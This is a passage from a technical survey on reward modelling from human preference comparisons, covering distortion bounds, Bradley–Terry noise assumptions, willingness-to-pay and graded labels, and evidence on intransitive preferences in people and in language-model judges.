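1. Divide the prompts into ten equal groups. Prompts in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, prompts in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. Below the top place, every prompt uses the same order.
2. Given these rankings, the algorithm settles on some mix of strategies. It can't use all ten favourites more than 10% of the time each, so at least one of them, say strategy 7, has a share of 10% or less.
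3. Now choose the utilities. For prompts in group 7, strategy 7 is worth 1 and the others almost nothing. For all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.
4. Using strategy 7 for everything would give an average utility of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The algorithm's mix gives at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, which is 5.7 times less.

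With √m groups, the best strategy earns at least 1/√m and the algorithm earns at most about 2/m, so the best strategy earns at least about √m/2 times as much. The rankings show each group's favourite but not which group has a strong preference.

When a model can distinguish some prompts, Zhao and colleagues assign prompts to groups at random. Any large class of prompts that the model treats alike then contains roughly equal numbers from every group, so the same argument works within each class. With enough prompts, a single assignment can achieve this balance for every classification the model could learn.

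### What if the model can tailor its strategy?

A model that could recognise each prompt in the example would use A on prompts 1 and 2 and B on prompt 3. Its total utility would be 3, higher than the compromise's. Noiseless comparisons would be enough to find this solution.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general bound that covers such cases. The distortion is at least of the order of √m or

N / (√(N(log R + K)) + K),

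whichever is smaller. Here N is the number of prompts, K is the number of classes into which the model can sort them, and R is the number of different ways it could learn to sort them. If K equals N, the expression is less than 1. The bound then has no force, since distortion can never be below 1.

Real models meet the condition if it is taken literally. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, log R could be around 10 billion. If we ignore constants and K, the bound for 100 strategies then requires about a trillion prompts. Far more prompts than that are possible, especially since Zhao and colleagues count every rewording as a separate prompt.

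The random groups are much less realistic. They allow two wordings of the same question to favour unrelated strategies. In practice, similar prompts usually call for similar answers, and a model can learn this. The theorem rules out a guarantee covering every possible utility function, but it doesn't show how much utility ordinary training loses.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the problem does arise when models learn to reason. Their example of a compromise strategy is backtracking, in which a model rechecks or undoes its own steps. This wastes time on easy problems but can prevent a wrong answer on hard ones. They examined DeepSeek R1's reasoning on ten questions and found that most of its backtracking was unnecessary. They infer that the model learned to backtrack habitually because it couldn't tell when backtracking was needed.

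They then tested whether comparisons would discourage this habit. For 50 questions from each of two benchmarks, MATH and LiveBench, they looked for two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, stood in for the human judge. Under standard instructions, it preferred the direct answer to the backtracking one by 78% to 22% on MATH and 52% to 41% on LiveBench. When the researchers used the shortest available answer of each type, it still preferred the direct answer, by 72% to 28% on MATH and 56% to 44% on LiveBench.

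This shows how a useful habit can lose individual comparisons, but the test was biased against backtracking. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test excluded cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. Real preference data would include some of those cases. The judge was also a model, and people may mind visible checking less.

### When noise supplies the missing unit

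Both proofs so far assume noiseless choices. If people instead choose i over j with probability

e^(u_i) / (e^(u_i) + e^(u_j))

on every prompt, the impossibility disappears. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the same noise scale everywhere, and inverting its link gives every gap in the same unit.

Zhao and colleagues reply that noise can follow a Bradley–Terry model and still hide the unit. In their Theorem 3.4, utilities are positive and i beats j with probability

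u_i / (u_i + u_j).

An answer worth 9 then beats an answer worth 3 in 75% of comparisons, and so does an answer worth 0.9 against one worth 0.3. The gain is 6 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Win rates here depend only on the ratio of the two utilities, so they don't measure the total importance of each prompt.

Replacing u with its logarithm turns the exponential version of the formula into the linear one, so no test on choices within a prompt could tell them apart. The exponential version adds each prompt's unknown constant to its utilities, which preserves the exchange rate between prompts, but the linear version multiplies the utilities by that constant, so the exchange rate is lost. The developer has to decide whether to add up the fitted scores or their exponentials.

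The distortion in Theorem 3.4 is of order m, larger than in the noiseless theorem. The increase comes from allowing some prompts to matter far more than others, not from the noise. The noiseless theorem holds even when each prompt's utilities add up to 1. The proof of Theorem 3.4 again finds a strategy that the algorithm rarely uses, then makes the prompts that favour it important and all the others nearly worthless.

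So noise solves the problem only if a developer has good reason to believe that the exponential formula describes the quantity to be maximised, that the noise scale is the same across prompts, and that people's inconsistency reflects value rather than difficulty. Whitfill and Slocum give an example in which the last assumption fails. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and almost everyone would prefer accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, but the stakes are much higher in the health case.

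Stronger preferences are somewhat more consistent. In HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, annotators also rate how strongly they prefer an answer, from 1 to 3. In one audit, *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* holds out one annotator and examines the pairs on which all the others agree. The held-out annotator agreed with them 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher.

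That is some support for using noise as a measure of strength, but it also shows where the method breaks down. Agreement was 100% both for pairs with an average strength of 2.0 and for pairs with an average of 2.8, so it couldn't distinguish a clear preference from a very strong one. (These rates overstate general agreement, since the audit left out pairs on which the other annotators disagreed.)

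Most datasets don't contain repeated choices. In the HelpSteer3 data that the same researchers used for training, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts had only one pair of answers. A reward model therefore has to estimate win rates by pooling similar prompts, which brings back the assumption that noise is equal across them.

The assumption seems reasonable for a narrow task, such as choosing between draft emails for similar requests, when the same kind of people make the comparisons and the gaps are moderate. It is much less plausible for a general chatbot that must weigh the tone of an email against the accuracy of medical advice.

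### How few numbers would be enough?

A learner doesn't need to replace all its comparisons with scores. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Amanatidis and co-authors on a voting rule called Acceptable Range Voting. With m strategies, the rule keeps distortion below a constant that doesn't depend on m, using a number of cardinal questions (ones that ask for scores) proportional to log² m.

A simple scheme shows why so few questions can be enough. The comparisons have already sorted the strategies for each prompt. The learner asks for the utility of the top strategy, then finds where in the ranking utility drops below a half of that value, a quarter, an eighth and so on, down to 1/m. There are about log₂ m such points, and binary search finds each one with about log₂ m questions. The learner then knows every utility that matters to within a factor of two.

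For 100 strategies, this takes about 50 questions per prompt instead of 100, and for a million strategies it takes about 400. But the learner still needs answers for each prompt, unless it generalises from the prompts it already has answers for.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest telling judges to declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better. In the example with three strategies, C would then tie with A on prompts 1 and 2, tie with B on prompt 3, and win its other comparisons, so it would rank first. They warn that this works only for tasks where a coarse notion of success is enough. Judges must also apply the same threshold to every prompt, so this method also needs a rough common unit.

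### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgements from five labelers, using money as the common unit. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Some versions of the task replaced money with a reference improvement worth 1.

The only change to training is that the learner adjusts the rewards to minimise the squared error between the stated sum and the difference in the two answers' rewards, instead of converting a choice into a probability. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, maximising these rewards selects the developer's preferred model. They assume that labelers report their values correctly and that an extra dollar always adds the same utility.

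They compared this method, cardinal DPO, with ordinary DPO in three experiments.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each model as a whole. Cardinal DPO chose a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, in which cardinal DPO succeeded 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. Counting wins was therefore good enough in most cases, but when accounting for the strength of each preference changed the choice, the new choice was usually better.

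This result may look somewhat better than it should. The labelers who named the sums also judged the models, and some may have judged them by adding up their own figures. Whitfill and Slocum also report that they tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced human judges and supplied exact gaps. Cardinal DPO reached an average reward 50% higher than ordinary DPO, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. Human labels are much noisier, so the experiment shows what cardinal information could achieve at best.

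The third experiment used the human judgements to train a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

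Cardinal DPO gained on valuable and substantive improvements and lost on style, with almost no change in overall accuracy, as one would expect if the sums helped the model set priorities. But most of these figures are close to the 50% that guessing would give, and the researchers report no significance tests for them. The results also depend on how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Cardinal DPO led in weighted accuracy by 75.6% to 47.2% with a weaker constraint and by 28.2% to 22.8% with a stronger one, so the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

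Stated sums also have weaknesses. Labelers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. They also didn't have to pay the sums they stated, although Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that hypothetical and real payments are usually fairly similar. To make the sums comparable across labelers, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's sums by their standard deviation. This corrects for differences in wealth and generosity, but it also removes real differences if one labeler happened to receive more important prompts.

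A labeler may also struggle to judge what a correct medical answer is worth to a stranger who will act on it. The theory requires the value the developer places on that answer, which could be much higher than what the labeler would pay for it.

Even so, the sums contain information that choices don't. A model trained on sums predicted held-out sums with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. That comparison favours the model trained for the task, but that model wouldn't have done better if the sums were only noise. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that Bradley–Terry must be wrong because the sums don't follow a logistic distribution. This is less convincing, since Bradley–Terry makes an assumption about the noise in each comparison and allows the gaps to have any distribution.

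### Slightly better, better, significantly better

Graded labels are a cheaper alternative to collect. The judge picks a phrase such as "slightly better" instead of naming a sum, and several public datasets already include them. Developers have improvised ways to use these labels. For Llama 2, Meta required a larger reward gap for stronger preferences, with margins of up to 3 units set by hand. HelpSteer2 multiplied the training loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference.

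Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn from the data how large a utility gap each label represents. In their model, the judge perceives the gap with logistic noise and gives the label whose interval contains the perceived gap. The learner estimates the boundaries between intervals together with the rewards.

Suppose the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the true gap is 2. The judge will say "significantly better" 27% of the time, "better" 35% and "slightly better" 20%. In the remaining 18% of cases, the judge will call the answers equal or prefer the other one. So even a single label gives some information about the size of the gap.

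On 448 held-out pairs, the best version of this method predicted the label to within one level 72.5% of the time. The best reward model trained with the improvised methods, with boundaries fitted afterwards, did so 48.7% of the time.

The gains on standard benchmarks were less consistent. Across two benchmarks, two datasets and three base models, the same version beat the best improvised method's average score in seven of twelve cases. Afsharrad and colleagues report that when their model ranked two answers wrongly, the average margin between them was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for ordinary Bradley–Terry. These margins are hard to compare because each model has its own unit of reward, and the penalty that keeps the boundaries small may also shrink all the rewards.

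These benchmarks check whether a model ranks two answers to the same prompt correctly, so they hardly test trade-offs between prompts. In one experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every training label by one level, and the benchmark score barely changed.

Using the labels to settle trade-offs depends on the assumption that all prompts share the same boundaries between labels. The labels provide a common unit if "slightly better" means the same gain for a medical answer as for an email, but not if people grade each prompt by its own standards. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* notes that if the boundaries vary freely between prompts, they can absorb any difference in noise scale, and the original problem returns.

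The same paper examines when strength labels could reveal a prompt's noise scale q. In its model, each comparison has a score of (gap − margin)/q, where the margin is a known number that depends on the label. For example, three answers might have margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Because the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up to the gap from A to C, adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the gaps and leaves (3 − 1 − 1)/q = 1/q, which reveals q. If the last margin were 2, the result would be zero for every q.

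Perfectly additive margins are therefore uninformative. The method also needs several comparisons per prompt, and only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts met this requirement, so the researchers trained a network to predict a scale from each prompt's features. They stress that the predicted scale may reflect errors in their auxiliary models as well as noise in human judgments.

Using the predicted scale did improve the chatbot. On 800 prompts, it beat a version with a constant scale 57.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). However, the judge was another reward model. The win rate also gives every prompt equal weight, so it can't show whether the improvements came where they mattered most.

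Judging each answer against two fixed levels of utility, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, can separate noise from utility more directly. Suppose an answer exceeds level 0 in 84% of judgements and level 1 in 50%. Under Gaussian noise, its average utility and noise scale are both 1. If it exceeded level 0 in only 54% of judgements and level 1 still in 50%, its average would still be 1, but its noise scale would be 10. The labels in the paper's experiments came from other reward models and language-model judges, so the common unit was only as reliable as those models and judges.

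Response times are another possible source, since people tend to decide faster when the utility gap is large. In simulations, *ResponseRank* used response times to recover the sizes of utility gaps better than Bradley–Terry did. But a long medical answer takes longer to read than a short email, regardless of the gap. Response times are therefore more reliable for comparing gaps in similar pairs than for comparing gaps across different prompts.

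### Training can discard the sizes again

Even correct gaps may have no effect on the final chatbot. The training method GRPO divides rewards by their spread separately for each prompt. With two answers per prompt, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differed by 10 or 1. A developer who has paid for cardinal labels would have to remove this step to benefit from them across prompts.

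*GOPO* (2026) argues that reward models learn from ordinal data, so training shouldn't have to rely on the sizes of their rewards. It deliberately discards the sizes and uses only the ranking. In the example of the medicines and the email, this would give both prompts equal weight. That is better than the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards, which favour the email by two to one, but still far from the true utilities, which favour the medical answer by ten to one.

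## Do real preferences contain cycles?

Real preferences sometimes form cycles, but it is hard to prove that any one person's do. Careless choices can look like a cycle, and so can a record that mixes choices people made for different reasons.

A cycle is worse than a failure of LST because it rules out utilities of any kind. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, then A's utility would have to be higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, ties aside, if there are no cycles, some set of scores puts every pair in the right order. The three emails to the professor have no cycle, so a reward model could rank them correctly even though no LST model can reproduce their probabilities.

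### Three sources of cycles

One careful person can produce a cycle by ignoring small differences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagines an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the higher score. Otherwise the employer picks the more experienced applicant. Here are three applicants who fit the story:

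| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z on experience, because the scores in each of those pairs differ by only 3 points. But Z beats X, because their 6-point difference is too large to ignore. The car buyers described earlier followed a similar rule, but their choices didn't form a cycle because the cars with better fuel economy were also more comfortable.

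Cycles can also arise when people use all the information. Suppose the employer gives 6 credits for each extra year of experience and squares the gap in IQ, so that large gaps count disproportionately. X leads Y by 12 − 9 = 3 credits, and Y leads Z by the same amount, but Z leads X by 36 − 24 = 12. Tversky proves that if people compare options one quality at a time and add up the advantages, then with three or more qualities they avoid all cycles only if every advantage is proportional to the difference in value. In that case, they would reach the same preferences by scoring each option separately and comparing the totals.

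The second source is disagreement within a group, as in the five-person panel described earlier. In the simplest case, three annotators rank the emails A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, which gives two-to-one majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this kind.

If three people ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (about 6%) would produce a majority cycle. For a very large group, the figure is about 9%. Real people usually agree more than random rankings do, which makes cycles rarer, but a chatbot can write a vast number of answers, so a cycle is more likely to exist somewhere among them. *Statistical Impossibility* shows that mild conditions are enough for one to appear. But a cycle among three poor answers is harmless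 if most people prefer a fourth answer to all of them.

The third source is randomness in what the options produce. Munos and colleagues adapt a classic puzzle about dice. Suppose answers have a quality from 1 to 9, and people always prefer the better one. Three chatbots each give one of three answers with equal probability:

- Chatbot 1 gives answers of quality 2, 4 or 9.
- Chatbot 2 gives answers of quality 1, 6 or 8.
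- Chatbot 3 gives answers of quality 3, 5 or 7.

Chatbot 1 beats chatbot 2, chatbot 2 beats chatbot 3, and chatbot 3 beats chatbot 1, each in five of the nine possible pairings of their answers. This cycle comes from counting wins while ignoring their size. All three chatbots have an average quality of 5. If chatbot 1's best answer improved from 9 to 12, chatbot 1 would have the highest average but would still lose to chatbot 3 in five of the nine pairings.

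### Why cycles are hard to prove

Comparing three options in pairs has eight possible sets of results. *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that are transitive, and the other two are cycles. Someone who decides each comparison by flipping a coin will therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Someone with a firm ranking can also produce a cycle by mistake. Suppose they compare three options in pairs, and each choice independently has probability e of being wrong. A cycle appears if only the comparison of the best and worst options is wrong, which has probability e(1 − e)², or if only the other two are wrong, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total is e(1 − e), so an error rate of 10% makes 9% of triples look cyclic.

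Asking each question many times removes most such errors, but not when people are indifferent. If all three true probabilities are 50%, the majorities will form a cycle about a quarter of the time, no matter how many choices one collects.

Repetition also creates a new problem, because people's circumstances change. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a student who meets an advisor three times a week and always offers a choice of two out of three places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). The advisor picks A over B in 20 of 30 cases, B over C in 20 of 30, and C over A in 20 of 30. The advisor always picks the nearer place but teaches in a different building each day, so the choices look irrational when pooled. The three days give the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, just like the three annotators. If the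 student had recorded the distances, a contextual model could have explained every choice.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. They ask whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, where the person follows some ranking on each occasion but not always the same one. A ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So under any mixture, the probabilities of the three statements add up to at most 2. This is the triangle inequality, and it gives different verdicts from weak transitivity:

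| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Weak transitivity | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advisor | 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.00 | Fails | Possible |
| The three emails | 55% | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | Holds | Possible |
| A second advisor | 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.10 | Holds | Impossible |
| A stronger cycle | 75% | 75% | 75% | 2.25 | Fails | Impossible |

The preferences among the emails could come from a population in which each person is consistent, with 50% ranking the emails A-B-C, 40% B-C-A, 5% B-A-C and 5% A-C-B.

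The right test depends on the question. A psychologist who wants to know whether a person is ever inconsistent at a single moment needs the mixture test. If a learner receives only the overall frequencies, they should be tested for weak transitivity, because no utilities can explain the advisor's 67% cycle unless the learner is also given the day.

Counting cycles can also mislead. Regenwetter and colleagues consider 102 options in a strict order, with one pair reversed. If the reversed options are two places apart, there is one cyclic triple. If they are the best and worst options, there are 100, because each option in between completes a cycle.

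### Tversky's experiments

Tversky designed five gambles to test whether people could be led into reliable cycles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 for gamble a to 11/24 for gamble e, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. The average winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose between neighbouring gambles by prize and between distant ones by chance.

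Eighteen Harvard undergraduates attended a preliminary session, and Tversky invited back the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they compared each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The first participant's results were:

| Choice | Frequency |
|---|---|
| a over b | 75% |
| b over c | 85% |
| c over d | 80% |
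| d over e | 85% |
| e over a | 85% |

Six of the eight participants violated weak transitivity, and Tversky's statistical test rejected it for five of them. Nearly all the violations occurred where the threshold rule predicted. One participant described the rule in an interview but wasn't sure whether it could lead to cycles. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

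The pattern depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate test with 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles. Only 6 met it when the differences in chance were larger, and only 8 when the differences in prize were smaller.

In the second experiment, another 36 students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 students who seemed to use a threshold, estimated its size, and built new sets of applicants around it. In the final session, 30.7% of triples were cyclic. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9%, and the threshold rule 30.2%.

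These results come from selected people choosing between specially designed options, and Tversky made no claim about how common cycles are in general. The instructions for the second experiment may also have encouraged the threshold rule, since they told students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.

### The dispute over the gambles

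The statistical evidence from the first experiment is weaker than it looked, because Tversky's test assumed a standard distribution for the test statistic, which doesn't apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one participant's violation of weak transitivity was significant. They also counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of the correction.

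Their own mixture test gave a similar result. Six of the eight participants exceeded the limits for a mixture of rankings, but only one did so significantly. The first participant's excess, for example, could easily be luck. A ranking can satisfy at most four of the five statements in the table above, so under a mixture their probabilities add up to at most 4. The observed frequencies add up to 4.10, but with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.19.

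Regenwetter and colleagues then looked beyond Tversky's data to 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices. Four violated the mixture model significantly, about as many as chance would produce. Majorities could still form cycles, since a mixture of rankings allows them. Among studies with many repeated choices per individual, one found no significant violations in five people, and another found them in 4 of 12 birds.

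They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students and no screening. The students chose among modern equivalents of the original gambles, a second set of cash gambles with equal average winnings, and a set of gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and movie rentals. Of the 54 tests, one for each student and set, only 2 showed a significant violation of the mixture model, and both came from the same student, in the two cash sets.

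This is good evidence that strong, stable cycles are rare, but it doesn't rule out mild ones. Regenwetter and colleagues estimate that their test would detect 77% of violations, but that figure is for probabilities drawn at random from all those the mixture model forbids. Someone whose true probabilities matched the first participant's frequencies would usually pass the test. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture of intransitive preferences might fit the same data. A 2005 analysis by Myung and co-authors favoured Tversky's conclusions over the alternatives they considered, but those did not include a mixture of rankings.

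The mixture test can also distinguish unstable preferences from intransitive ones. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied it to people with damage to a part of the brain involved in decisions. Their choices varied between occasions but remained transitive, as the title indicates.

Response times can hint at the size of a utility gap, and they also help show whether a majority of choices reflects a real preference or only noise. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani combine response times with choice frequencies, without assuming a particular shape for the noise. They apply the method to two data sets and conclude that a substantial proportion of the transitivity violations are genuine, and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices can account for them.

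This is the strongest recent evidence for cycles within individuals. It is consistent with the finding that such cycles are uncommon, because even a large share of a small number of violations is a small number. It depends on the link between strength of preference and speed of choice, which differences in reading time can distort.

### People who compare chatbot answers

Few researchers have directly measured cycles in the preferences of people who compare chatbot answers, even in 2025 and 2026. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large collection of preference data, calls human preferences "often intransitive" but cites a source for this instead of reporting a measured rate.

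One reason is that most data sets can't reveal a cycle. Detecting one requires comparing every pair among at least three answers to the same prompt, but nearly all prompts in the HelpSteer3 training data have only one pair of answers.

Even very large data sets may not show whether preferences contain cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Nearly all come from websites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers who built the original collection inferred that people preferred a comment to an earlier one if it had a higher score. Preferences inferred from scores can't form cycles, even if the voters' own preferences do.

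Developers may also remove cycles before training. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* pipeline looks for groups of inconsistent judgements, then corrects them or gives them less weight if they contradict a trusted reward model. This makes a Bradley–Terry model easier to fit, but it treats real disagreement between annotators as a mistake.

The evidence that annotators are inconsistent about close comparisons is stronger. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers and said whether one was slightly or much better. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later. Their "slightly better" judgements were so unreliable that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test reward models. Such unreliability would produce many apparent cycles, so a cycle rate for annotators would mean little without repeated judgements to compare it with.

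There is also evidence of the kind of disagreement that can cause majority cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) analyses votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. The paper estimates that 59% of the votes follow a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, 26% follow one that protects doctors and executives at their expense, and the remaining 15% follow a third ranking.

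Such disagreement doesn't guarantee a cycle. If 59% of votes followed one ranking without error, the majority would agree with that ranking on every pair. A majority cycle requires either a more even split or enough noise in the largest group for the minorities to decide close pairs.

### Language models as judges

Researchers have measured cycles in the choices of language models that act as judges. Jahan and colleagues asked three models to judge long answers and report these rates:

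| Model judge | Cycle rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

These rates describe only the model judges, not the human preferences collected in *LFQA-HP-1M*. *Pairwise or Pointwise* (2025) reports a similar rate, 10.8%, for the small model Llama-3-8B.

It is unclear how much inconsistency these figures imply, because they could be percentages of testable triples or of all triples. Jahan and colleagues call a triple testable only if the first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If the figures are percentages of testable triples, random choices would give 50%, and independent errors in about 2%, 5% and 6% of choices would be enough to explain the figures. If they are percentages of all triples, random choices would give 25%, and the required error rates would be about 5%, 14% and 19%.

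But the errors probably aren't independent. Jahan and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, and took the majority of three runs. A more likely cause is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first or second. A judge that always picked the first answer would choose A from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A, which forms a cycle even though the judge has no preference among the answers. GPT-4o had the lowest cycle rate, and its accuracy also changed least when the answers were swapped.

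*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found that more capable models produced fewer cycles. Across 20 models, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67 on a set of questions from Quora. Models with a strong position bias were more likely to produce cycles. Excluding them left 14 models and weakened the correlation to −0.60. The rank correlation weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant. Capability may therefore reduce cycles partly by reducing position bias. The rates for GPT-4o and its contemporaries probably overstate the problem in the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

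### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's choices, like those of a group, might come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each: which of two jokes is funnier, whom a car should sacrifice, which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models compared every pair many times, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders of presentation.

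The researchers first checked whether one ranking with independent noise could explain the results. They fitted a table of probabilities in which a larger lead in Borda score never means a lower chance of winning, simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it, and compared how far the real and simulated choices fell short of strong transitivity. The real choices fell further short in nearly every case. This held when the wording and order were fixed, so position bias alone can't explain it.

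The test doesn't measure how common cycles are, because preferences can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle, as the three emails do. Some of the violations were tiny. The average shortfall exceeded what chance would produce by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The test is also approximate, because it uses gaps in Borda score instead of gaps in utility.

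Some preferences formed clear cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each choice, the model draws one ranking at random, then uses either that ranking's Bradley–Terry probabilities or, with some probability, a coin flip. On pairs of items left out of the fitting, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest improvements for car dilemmas and half-lives.

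On factual questions, the different rankings seem to reflect confusion about particular items. Denver, for example, is the 19th-largest US city. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, with a combined weight of 41%, place it third, while the ranking with the most weight places it 41st. Of the triples that include Denver, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall.

But a mixture of rankings can't be the whole explanation. For Gemma 4 31B, the fitted mixture contains essentially one ranking for the car dilemmas and one for half-lives. A single Bradley–Terry ranking, with or without coin flips, always satisfies strong transitivity, yet this model's choices violated it by about 3 percentage points more than chance on both tasks. Chawla and colleagues mention two other possible causes, comparisons on several qualities at once and noise that is correlated between items.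 They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from multiple rankings.

### How common are cycles?

Strong cycles appear to be rare when one person chooses between ordinary options. They are most likely when one quality improves in small steps as another gets worse, as in Tversky's gambles. A chatbot's candidate answers could have this structure if, for example, each is slightly longer and more accurate than the last, but nobody seems to have tested annotators on such a series.

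Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent, so cycles are probably more common in groups than in individuals, especially when opinion splits into several camps of similar size. How often majority cycles occur among annotators is still unknown.

Model judges of the GPT-4o generation produced cycles in roughly 5–15% of the triples researchers tested, and position bias probably accounts for some of these. There are no comparable rates for cycles between whole chatbots. The dice example shows that such cycles can occur even when every judge is consistent, but the example depends on three chatbots of nearly equal overall quality. If one chatbot gives better answers than another almost every time, its lead is too large for a cycle of this kind.

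## Does the answer depend on how and by whom the options are compared?

People's choices depend on which two options they see, how the options appear and who is choosing. Contextual LST can account for some of this by letting each option's utility depend on recorded facts, such as whether the student is reading on a phone. But it can't represent an option whose appeal depends on what it is compared with, and it leaves out the order of presentation and any unrecorded facts about the judge. All of these can distort the fitted utilities without producing a cycle.

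### The rival option

Suppose someone can't decide between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, and picks each half the time. Now add a $10 bonus to the Paris trip. They would always choose this over Paris without the bonus, but they would choose it over Rome perhaps 52% of the time, because $10 is small next to the differences between the two cities.

LST can't produce these choices. Paris and Rome split evenly, so under LST they would have the same utility, and Paris with the bonus would beat both equally often. Strong transitivity also fails, since it would require Paris with the bonus to beat Rome 100% of the time. There is still no cycle, because Paris with the bonus is the best option and the other two tie.

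This is the similarity effect, in which people choose more consistently between similar options than between dissimilar ones with the same gap in utility. He and Natenzon trace the idea to a 1958 paper by the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, and the Paris version to Tversky. Carroll and De Soete (1991) give the same example with Hawaii and Acapulco in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*. They consider strong transitivity reasonable for options that differ in one quality, such as amounts of money, but not for options that differ in several.

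He and Natenzon collect three experiments with this pattern:

| Experiment | i over j | j over k | i over k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison inmates pick the larger of two rectangles | 85% | 50% | 67% |
| Students choose between lotteries | 95% | 50% | 78% |
| Female túngara frogs choose between mating calls | 63% | 84% | 69% |

Strong transitivity would require at least 85%, 95% and 84% in the last column. In the first experiment, rectangles j and k have equal areas, and i is slightly larger than both but closer in shape to j than to k. Which rectangle is larger has a correct answer, so differences in taste can't explain the result. The inmates found the same difference in area easier to see when the shapes were alike. In the second experiment, lottery i is an improved version of j, while k is a riskier lottery that each student liked about as much as j.

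### Dividing by a distance

Moderate utility models account for the effect by dividing the utility gap by a distance:

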